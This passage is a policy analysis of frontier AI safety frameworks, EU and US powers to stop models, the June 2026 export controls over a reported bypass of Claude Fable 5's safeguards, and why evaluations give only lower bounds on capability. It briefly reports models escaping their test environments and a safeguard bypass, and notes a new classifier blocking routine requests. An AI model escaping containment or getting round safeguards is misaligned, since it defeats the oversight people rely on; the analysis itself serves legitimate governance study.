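Some companies have gone into more detail. Meta's framework describes a threat scenario in which a model breaks into a fully patched corporate network and completes the attack without human help, for much less than criminals would charge. OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement is met when a major advance in model capability takes one-fifth as long as it did in 2024 and that pace lasts for several months. An outsider with access to the company's records could at least partly check whether this threshold had been met.

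### Thresholds that are too high or too vague

The design's most obvious weakness is that a company can set a threshold so high that its models rarely reach it. The EU code offers some protection, because a signatory must explain in its framework how its tiers keep risks acceptable, and the AI Office can question that explanation. California's act has no comparable test, though its definition of catastrophic risk gives some guidance on what the thresholds should cover. The attorney general could perhaps argue that a framework that plainly fails to cover such risks does not satisfy the act, but the act does not set out how to judge this.

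A breach is also easier to prove when the promise is precise. Suppose one company promises to withhold any model that raises novices' success in a defined laboratory task by ten percentage points, while another promises to consider appropriate measures after "meaningful uplift". The attorney general could prove a breach by the first company from a single trial report. Against the second, the state would have to persuade a court that the uplift was meaningful and that the company had not really considered appropriate measures. SB 53 therefore gives a cautious lawyer a reason to prefer vague wording, as OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project over an ambiguous safeguard suggests.

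Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used expressions such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" in their frameworks when describing serious steps like pausing development. OpenAI's framework makes the company's leadership responsible for all final decisions, including whether to accept the remaining risk.

Some thresholds also depend on what rival models can do. Meta's applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, so it does not apply if another company has already released a model that enables the same attack. Withholding the second model may prevent little additional harm. But if every company reasons this way, one careless release can weaken safeguards across the industry.

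### Changing the policy

Developers can also amend their policies, and have done so repeatedly. The draft framework that xAI published in February 2025 included specific capability thresholds and a commitment to have outside red teams test the company's safeguards. The final version in August dropped both. xAI's Grok 4, released in July, performed above the draft's thresholds in cyber tests, according to an outside assessment cited by Stelling and colleagues.

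Google DeepMind made its thresholds less precise. Version 2.0 of its framework had two cyber thresholds with numerical benchmarks, and version 3.0 replaced them with one general definition. The earlier threshold for AI research gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of substantial acceleration, but the new text refers only to "historical rates". Version 3.0 also allows the company to justify a release by comparing the added risk with the risk from competitors' models. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for either company's changes, though they note that internal practice may have become stricter as the public text became looser.

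In the same study, Anthropic is an example of a company that explained itself. Its 2025 policy committed it to pausing the training of more capable models if it could not put the required safeguards in place. But the policy already allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if a competitor developed a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, on the grounds that Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk.

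Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, adopted in February 2026, removed the commitment to pause unilaterally. Semafor reported that Anthropic made the change to avoid slowing its development, and that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This reasoning has some merit, because a careful company that stops while others continue loses influence over the technology without preventing the danger. But the condition weakens the pause when it may matter most, in a close race where no company has a significant lead and all are under pressure to be less careful.

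Both legal systems now require companies to explain changes to their frameworks. In California, a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. EU signatories must keep a changelog that gives reasons for changes and send the updated framework to the AI Office within five business days of approving it.

Neither SB 53 nor the European code requires a company to get permission before changing a threshold. If tests show that a new model has crossed a company's biological threshold and the company raises the threshold the next day, SB 53 requires it to publish the change and a justification, but doesn't specify whether the new threshold can apply to the earlier result. The European code makes this harder because a framework must remain at least state of the art after every update, and its tiers must still keep the risks acceptable.

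In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework", which Stelling and colleagues considered less comprehensive than the company's main policy. The civil penalty applies when a developer breaks its "frontier AI framework", so a promise that appears only in another document may be harder to enforce, unless a court decides that the document also fits the act's broad definition of a framework.

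### How the frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues graded the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered four equally weighted areas: how companies identify risks, analyse them, treat them and govern the whole process. The researchers scored each company from 0% to 100% on each criterion, giving more credit for firm commitments than for discretionary ones. They published their reasons for the scores and the passages they relied on.

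Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Anthropic's score is for its 2025 policy, so it does not reflect the removal of the pause commitment.

Thresholds were among the weaker points. No company scored above 50% for describing its capability thresholds in words, and eight of the twelve scored 10% or less for quantifying them. None expressed the risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity, or gave a quantitative target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. Four companies shared the best score, 50%, for commitments to halt development when safeguards fall short.

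The researchers read only the companies' frameworks, so the low totals don't show that the companies are careless in practice. The scores leave out good unpublished procedures and don't reflect whether a company keeps its published promises. The researchers also graded the presence of a commitment, not its quality, so a company could score well for a clear threshold that was far too high to prevent harm. The marks also depend on judgement, and SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

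A different method can change the ranking. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20% in this study, but AI Lab Watch, another assessor that also considers evidence beyond the frameworks, gave them 5% and 20%. The narrower method is still useful for laws such as SB 53 because it focuses on written promises, which are what the attorney general can enforce.

### Could regulators write better thresholds?

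Leaving thresholds to developers makes more sense if regulators would do no better, and the study gives some support for this view. It calculates that a company adopting the industry's best practice on every criterion would score 75% for governance but only 39% for risk analysis, which includes setting thresholds. It suggests that companies could borrow governance methods from older industries, whereas good methods for analysing the risks of advanced AI may not exist yet. A regulator setting a numerical biological threshold today would face the same difficulty.

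A statutory threshold would also be slow to change. The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 stresses that any framework for regulating AI has to keep pace with the technology. A company can revise its thresholds within weeks of discovering that a test is too easy, while a legislature may take years. In the meantime, the law would burden developers of harmless models if the threshold were too low, or in effect give dangerous models official approval if it were too high.

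But this defence is more convincing for the level of a threshold than for how it is defined. A regulator could, without knowing how much uplift is too much, require every company to specify the user it has in mind, the baseline for comparison and the test that will decide whether the threshold has been crossed. It could also forbid companies to apply a new, higher threshold to a model they have already tested. The study's overall figures suggest there is room for such rules, since a company that combined the best existing practices would score 54%, three times the median.

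The EU code already takes some of these steps by requiring measurable tiers, safety margins and written justifications. The European Commission's AI Office also chairs a taskforce of signatories meant to make companies apply the code consistently. The office receives unredacted frameworks, so it can compare companies' thresholds and ask why one company's are much higher than another's. These comparisons could gradually produce a common standard, but that standard would depend on what the leading companies are willing to do. The code defines best practice as what providers of these models accept, and the state of the art as work that goes beyond that.

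California has no equivalent review. From 2027 its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the act's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. Those definitions determine who must write a framework, but the act does not require the department to assess the thresholds in those frameworks.

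## Test results that let a government stop a model

A developer that misjudges its own model can leave it on the market unless a public authority has the power to step in. The European Commission has held enforceable powers to do so since 2 August 2026. The United States has no statute written for this purpose, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department's use of export controls led Anthropic to switch off its two most capable models worldwide. Members of Congress and Anthropic have proposed more formal procedures.

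### The European Commission's powers

Article 92 of the AI Act allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose model if the information obtained from the provider is insufficient to assess whether the provider is complying with the act, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It can also request access to the model through an API (an interface that lets outside software send requests to the model) or other technical means, including source code.

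Through an ordinary API, the experts would test the product that customers use, with its safeguards running. They would need a version without those safeguards to find out what the underlying model can do. The article's reference to other technical means seems broad enough to cover access to such a version.

Under Article 93 the Commission can then ask the provider to mitigate a systemic risk at EU level if its evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about that risk. It can also ask the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The article requires only that these requests be necessary and appropriate, without the serious and substantiated concern needed for mitigation. But EU law also requires the Commission to act proportionately, so it would struggle to defend a recall that rested on weaker evidence than a request for mitigation.

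Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently ignores one of these requests or refuses access for an evaluation. The fine can be up to 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and let the provider respond. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A provider can also offer commitments before the Commission fines it, and if the Commission accepts them, it can make them binding and close the matter.

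As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced an evaluation, a restriction or a fine under these articles. Its only known step against OpenAI and Anthropic has been to send them questions about models that escaped their test environments, which could lead to an evaluation if the answers are insufficient. It is less clear what the Commission could do about a dangerous model that a company uses only internally, because restriction, withdrawal and recall all concern a model's availability on the market.

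### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), the most detailed American proposal, would explicitly cover internal use. Its lead sponsors are Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the bill was introduced on 23 July 2026 and referred to two House committees. It was still in committee in September and does not appear to have become law by early December.

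The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require the largest developers to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. This would apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and that, over the previous three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The verifier would see unredacted records and report at least every six months on whether the developer's safeguards were adequate, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If new capabilities undermined an earlier favourable finding, the verifier would have seven days to file a supplementary report.

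Because the developer hires the verifier, the verifier might be reluctant to raise an alarm. To counter this, the Commerce Department would have to revoke the verifier's licence if a model the verifier had approved turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy.

The government could stop a model only if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to harm on SB 53's scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve one of the following:

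- help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- a cyberattack, or conduct equivalent to a serious crime, by a model without meaningful human oversight;
- a model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

Such a risk is imminent if it is "present or impending". Literally, this refers to when the risk exists, rather than when the harm would occur. A model that could help someone build a weapon over the next two years poses a risk today, even if nobody would be hurt until the weapon was ready. A court might read "imminent" more narrowly, since otherwise the word would exclude very little.

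### From a verifier's finding to an order

Suppose a verifier determines that a new model lacks adequate safeguards in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The verifier must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce as soon as practicable, and within 72 hours. The Secretary must consider the referral but does not have to act on it. The Secretary could also act without a referral, for example if federal testers found the danger themselves.

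The quickest response is a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination that the risk exists. The developer would normally receive notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip this step by explaining in writing why the danger left no time for it. The order takes effect the day the Secretary serves it.

The developer then has until 15 March to request a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of receiving the request, so by 14 April at the latest. At the hearing, the Secretary must disclose the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it, a standard the bill does not define. A hearing officer chosen by the Secretary may preside. The provisional order lapses on 19 April, 45 days after service, unless a final order has replaced it or a hearing decision has brought the date forward.

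A final order requires a written finding that states its factual basis and main reasons. If the Commerce Department has published methods for assessing such risks, the Secretary must also prepare a technical assessment that applies them. Evaluation results would matter most in this assessment, but the bill does not require the department to publish any methods. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding on current facts. Each order must also specify what would lead to its removal.

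Except for constitutional claims, courts could not review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one. A federal court in Washington could then set the final order aside if it was arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful, but filing a case would not suspend the order. Violating an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and a wilful violation could lead to up to ten years in prison.

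Instead of stopping a model entirely, the Secretary could limit an order to particular users, purposes or channels of access, or apply it only while specified safeguards were missing. Unless the order provided otherwise, it would also cover fine-tuned versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs, so a developer could not avoid the order by releasing a slightly altered copy.

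The bill would override state requirements on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (US House of Representatives) lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws the bill targets.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026, Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating a draft bill that would give the decision to a judge. The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, which draws on Politico's reporting, describes a starting point similar to the FRONTIER Act's. An evaluator from a Commerce Department registry would have 72 hours to report an imminent threat of harm on the same scale. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control.

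The department would then have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. No other official or agency could suspend its development, release or internal use. The draft is still a company's proposal and does not appear to have been introduced in Congress by early December.

The two proposals differ in whether the model stays available while the evidence is in dispute. Under the FRONTIER Act, the model can be offline while the developer argues that the Secretary is wrong. Under Anthropic's draft, the model stays in use until the government has persuaded a judge. If the model is helping someone prepare an attack, even a few days' delay could be harmful. If the finding is mistaken, an immediate order could cut off hospitals, software companies and security teams from the model for no benefit.

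A judge would be independent of an administration that may have its own quarrel with the developer. But few judges could assess a dispute over how to test a model's hacking ability, so their rulings would depend heavily on the evaluator's report. Anthropic also has an interest in a procedure that makes its models harder to stop, although it would protect competitors' models too.

### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

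Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal took another approach in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy, and developers would have to take part before releasing an advanced model, again defined as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. They would have to hand over whatever the department needed for testing, potentially including the model's code and its weights (the numerical parameters that training produces). Violations would cost at least $1 million a day. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill does not appear to have become law by early December 2026.

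The bill does not set a pass mark, so a test result would not by itself stop a model's release. A company would have to take part in the programme before releasing a model, even a harmless one, but could then release it despite an alarming result unless another law prevented it. The programme would give the government information before release, and the department would use what it learned to propose a permanent system of oversight to Congress, possibly including licensing.

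### The export controls of June 2026

The US government has already restricted two models without any such law. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. These include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests and answers that look like harmful cyber work.

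On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also contacted officials that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" but giving no details.

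Anthropic did not do so, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to obtain a licence before giving access to either model to any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including its own employees. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), based on a copy that Bloomberg saw, reports that Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

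The letter did not forbid Anthropic from serving Americans, but the company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), called the letter the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

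### What each side said about the evidence

The government never published a technical case. Officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Fortune (2026). One told Axios that rival models did not pose the same threat because they did not exceed the level Mythos had set. Officials also complained about Anthropic's attitude. A source familiar with the government's thinking said it would not have issued the order if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic of refusing to fix the bypass, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* (2026). He denied that the order was linked to the administration's earlier disputes with the company.

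Jeffrey Kessler gave the fullest public account at a congressional hearing in July. He heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). When members asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He did not describe any test or result.

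On the day of the order, Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. The company said it had also reviewed a demonstration in which the model identified a few minor software flaws that were already known. It added that other public models could find the same flaws without anyone bypassing their safeguards.

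In its 30 June statement, Anthropic disclosed a detail missing from its earlier one, that in one case in Amazon's report, Fable 5 had also produced code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic therefore tried the same task on eight other models, and all of them, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, produced the same demonstration. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also found the same flaws as Fable 5.

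Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic gave it to her. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents, and that the researchers had gotten the kind of help defenders need.

The public evidence favors Anthropic's account of what the bypass produced. Anthropic named the models it compared, and an outside expert who had read the report agreed with it. But the company ran the comparison on its own product while trying to get it back on sale, and the government may have had classified results. Guru Baran, a cybersecurity journalist, reported in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) that reviewers at the National Security Agency had also raised concerns, but nobody has published their findings.

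### Anthropic's objection

Anthropic obeyed the order but argued that a narrow bypass should not lead to the recall of a product with hundreds of millions of users. It wrote that every developer's safeguards have weaknesses of this kind, and that the same standard would therefore stop nearly all new releases. The company, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and none had found a universal jailbreak.

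The company did not object to the government having the power to block a release. It asked for a statutory process that was transparent, fair, clear and "grounded in technical facts".

Four House members, including Obernolte, raised similar concerns with Lutnick on 18 June in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (US House of Representatives, 2026). They asked which tests supported the decision, whether other models had the same capability, whether the department had held those models to the same standard, and what would persuade it to lift the restrictions. Five weeks later, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would answer some of those questions in future cases by requiring a written finding and stated criteria for removal.

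### How the controls ended

Lutnick relaxed the controls in two steps. On 26 June he allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees and to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, but Fable 5 remained restricted. In a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he wrote that the department had evaluated the "diversion risks" (the danger that the model would reach the wrong users) and that appropriate safeguards were in place.

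He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring public access to Fable 5 the next day. According to a letter that Reuters saw, reported by Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Anthropic had agreed to three things:

- to look for security risks and address them;
- to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
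- to report malicious activity to the government.

Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

None of the reported conditions requires a particular test result, but Anthropic did change the safeguards whose failure had apparently led to the order. It trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. According to Anthropic, government testers at CAISI evaluated the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong.

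The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests and passes them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, some users complained within days that Fable 5 had become more restrictive in routine coding and basic biology.

### A disputed legal basis

Export controls normally stop sensitive goods and technology from reaching particular countries or users. Lutnick's order relied on two provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown examines in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, a regulation, lets the Bureau of Industry and Security tell a company it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence.

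The regulation concerns a limited set of countries, including China and Russia, but the order covered all foreign nationals, even those from close allies. The order also treated the use of a model over the internet as an export. The bureau had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export unless the technology or source code was transferred. A bill pending in Congress would authorise the bureau to regulate remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought the bureau lacked that power.

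The government might argue that a foreign company can copy some of a model's abilities by collecting the model's answers and training another model on them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this argument is enough, because the regulations do not treat potential access to a technology as a release of it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers. The department lifted the controls a week later.

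Kessler told Congress that export-control letters of this kind do not require formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. He added that companies now know his bureau has "tools" at its disposal if they don't follow the voluntary process under Executive Order 14409.

### Capability and access

Much of the dispute came from confusing evidence that a model has a capability, which comes from testing it without safeguards, with evidence that the public can use that capability, which comes from testing the finished product.

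Amazon's report gave the government new information about access to the model's capabilities by describing a weakness in the safeguards. The government could already have known that the underlying model was powerful, because Anthropic had given an earlier version, Mythos Preview, to selected government and industry partners in April. A source close to Anthropic also told Axios that the company had repeatedly notified the government of Fable 5's release date and received no objection.

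The seriousness of a safeguard bypass depends on what it lets attackers do that they couldn't do already. Suppose a model without safeguards can complete 80 of 100 attack tasks, and older public models can complete 20. Researchers find a bypass that gets the guarded version to complete 15, all of them among those 20. The capability result is 80 and the access result is 15, but the bypass gives attackers nothing they couldn't already get from older models. If it had unlocked 60 tasks, the case for stopping the model would have been much stronger, even though the underlying model had the same capabilities.

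Officials could reply that a bypass unlocking 15 easy tasks today may unlock 60 after a month of work by a determined attacker. This worry is reasonable, and testers can investigate it by trying to extend the bypass to tasks that only the stronger model can do. Anthropic reported that the bypass had exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos, and the government has not published a test showing otherwise.

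The remedy also depends on whether the concern is access or capability. A company can fix an access problem by improving its safeguards or limiting who may use the model, but the model's capability remains after those changes. The Commerce Department's decisions fit a concern about access. On 26 June it released Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to organisations it had approved, while the better-protected Fable 5 stayed offline because anyone could sign up for it. Fable 5 later returned with a new classifier, and Anthropic reported no change to the underlying model.

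These remedies depend on the developer keeping control of the model. If the developer publishes the weights, users can run the model on their own computers, remove its safeguards and train it further. Test results for the model without safeguards are then close to a measure of what the public can do with it.

Anthropic has begun work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a common scale for the severity of a bypass. The draft scale covers four things: how far the bypass takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Such a scale would give officials a better basis for an order than the mere existence of a bypass, but the companies drafting it would also be subject to such orders.

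Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could have restricted Fable 5 alone until Anthropic had repaired the safeguard, and would have had to give reasons. The bill would make its procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But a government that wanted to avoid the procedure could claim, as in June, that it was acting against foreign military intelligence. A provisional order that lasted only 18 days, as the June controls did, would also end before any court could review it on anything other than constitutional grounds.

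It is also unclear whether Anthropic's main defence would work under the bill. The definition of catastrophic risk covers help with a weapon only if that help is "not publicly available", which would seem to exclude anything a rival's public model can provide. But a separate exception for public information applies only if the information is available from a source other than a foundation model, the bill's term for general-purpose AI models. Anthropic could cite the first provision to argue that its comparison with eight other models puts its own model outside the definition. The Secretary could cite the second to argue that the help is still dangerous even if several companies' models provide it.

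## Why a test can show a capability but not its absence

OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level after its experts guided the model to working attacks on hardened systems. If those attacks had failed, OpenAI could not have been as confident that Astra was below that level. An EU provider that submits low scores to escape the "systemic risk" class has the same problem, and so does a Californian developer that releases a model without extra safeguards because the model failed a test.

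### The argument in four steps

1. If a model completes a task, it can do that task under at least some conditions.
2. If it fails, testers learn only that it did not do the task under the conditions they tried.
3. Testers cannot try every condition under which somebody might use the model.
4. A measured score is therefore a lower bound. The model can do at least this much, and possibly more.

"Conditions" here include the wording of the prompt, the tools and time the model gets, the number of attempts, any further training, and the skill of the person using it.

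A single success can show that an AI system is capable of a task. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) asked an AI agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It succeeded, with one avoidable human intervention after it lost track of some login credentials. This shows that such an agent can publish an app, but if the chance of success is low, we can learn little from one success about a typical attempt.

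A low success rate matters more for some harms than for others. An attacker who can run a hacking agent a thousand times, and see at once which attempt worked, needs only one success. Someone trying to grow a pathogen in a home laboratory gets far fewer attempts and may not be able to tell which one worked.

Failures are harder to interpret because they can have causes unrelated to ability. Kapoor and colleagues mention agents that get stuck on a CAPTCHA (a puzzle websites use to block bots) or hit a limit on how many requests they may send. An automatic scorer would record both as failures at the task.

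Many researchers accept this conclusion. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), which came out of a meeting of more than 100 people from 11 countries, states that current tests are "not yet sufficient to rule out" a given harmful capability or behaviour. It cites an AI system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions when users asked in Morse code, which researchers discovered only after its release. That was a failure of safeguards, but a capability test can fail in the same way if nobody thinks to try the conditions under which the capability appears. Researchers who met again in Singapore in May 2026 repeated the judgement and added that the worst behaviour found in an assessment is typically only a lower bound on the worst harm a model could do.

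### What a run of failures proves

Even under fixed conditions, a model that rarely succeeds can look like one that never does. If each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Suppose a model fails all 60 of its attempts at a task. If its true success rate were 5%, this would happen only 4.6% of the time, so testers can be about 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 5%, but not that it is zero. The upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 failures in a row. At about $1,000 a run, the cost of the app experiment, that would come to $3 million.

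| True success rate | Chance of no success in 60 attempts | Chance of no success in 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.6% | practically zero |
| 1% | 55% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 94% | 61% |

If a model's true success rate on a task is 1%, testers who stop after 60 attempts will more often than not see no successes. An attacker using the same model in the same way, but making 500 attempts, will succeed at least once 99% of the time.

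More attempts reduce this sampling error but not the error from weak elicitation. If the testers' software lacks a tool that the task requires, the success rate under their set-up may be zero. Sixty thousand failures would then give a very precise estimate of that rate, but they wouldn't show how often a user with the tool would succeed.

### How much a result should change the estimate

The value of a negative result depends on how often the test misses a capability the model has. The following figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for a real test of this kind.

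In a hypothetical group of 100 models, 20 have a dangerous capability. A test flags 12 of those 20, a sensitivity of 60%, and wrongly flags 4 of the other 80, a false positive rate of 5%. Of the 16 flagged models, 12 have the capability, so a positive result raises the probability that a model has the capability from 20% to 75%. Of the 84 unflagged models, 8 have it, so a negative result lowers that probability only to 9.5%.

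With a sensitivity of 90%, the test misses 2 capable models instead of 8. A negative result then lowers the probability to 2.6%, because 2 of the 78 unflagged models have the capability. A negative result can therefore be strong evidence if the test has high sensitivity.

A test's sensitivity is hard to establish because measuring it directly requires models already known to have the capability, and for new and dangerous capabilities, such models may not exist.

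### A laboratory trial that found no significant effect

Designers of a human trial can at least calculate how likely the trial is to detect an effect of a given size. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports this calculation for the largest public trial of whether AI models help novices with laboratory work related to making viruses.

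Between June and August 2025, 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. Participants worked alone and received safety training but no instruction in laboratory methods. The assessors didn't know which group each sample came from.

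The main measure was how many participants completed three core tasks: keeping cells alive, assembling DNA and producing a virus commonly used in research. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

Other measures favored the AI group. In the cell task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also got further through the intermediate steps. In an analysis added after the trial, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI access multiplied success at a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a moderate drop in success to more than a doubling.

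The trial was less sensitive than planned because so few people in either group completed the core tasks. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete them. At the actual completion rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. If someone had thought a doubling 20% likely beforehand, a null result would lower that only to about 14%, assuming a 5% false-positive rate.

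The result is better evidence against a large effect than against a small one. Active Site, which ran the trial, wrote in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". This surprised many specialists. In a companion survey, experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to succeed. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* that their forecasts of biological risk converged once they saw the results and each other's estimates.

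### What the trial left untested

Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI models and no software built to guide them through laboratory work, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. Better training or tools might have produced a larger effect, although participants who used the models more did not do better in the cell task.

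Other features of the trial made the work easier than a real attempt. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified the DNA task and let participants do the tasks separately instead of carrying one project from start to finish. So a large effect in this trial would not have proved that novices could make a virus on their own.

One explanation for why participants failed was that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill people acquire by doing something and can't easily get from text. If so, better models might not help much. A later study, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), tested this explanation against chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks from the DNA task.

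In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had asked for the correct DNA fragments, but only 12 of them (21%) completed the task, which made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 of the 56 had used a combination of fragments and a method that could have worked. Many of the others had asked for several fragments, only some of them correct, and then used the wrong ones. Measured against those 29, the success rate for the hands-on part was 41%.

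Incorrect advice from the models therefore explains part of the failure, and the reanalysis found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. By the time the trial's results appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session, developers had released newer models. A regulator who relied on the null result would have had evidence about models that were no longer the most capable.

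### Trials on paper and on screen

No published trial seems to have repeated the laboratory work with 2026 models. Later studies have tested whether models help people answer questions or write plans, which is quicker and safer.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) used models of roughly the same generation as those in the laboratory trial. Its 57 novices worked on computer-based biology problems, some for up to 13 hours. Those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

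Yet the models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help, so the novices were not getting all they could from the models. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* gives figures for one of the tests, a set of virology troubleshooting questions. Experts averaged 22%, novices with models 28%, and the latest models alone 55% to 61%. Part of the gap between the assisted novices and the latest models exists because those models are newer than the ones the novices used, but the gap still suggests that an assisted novice can score far below a model's ability.

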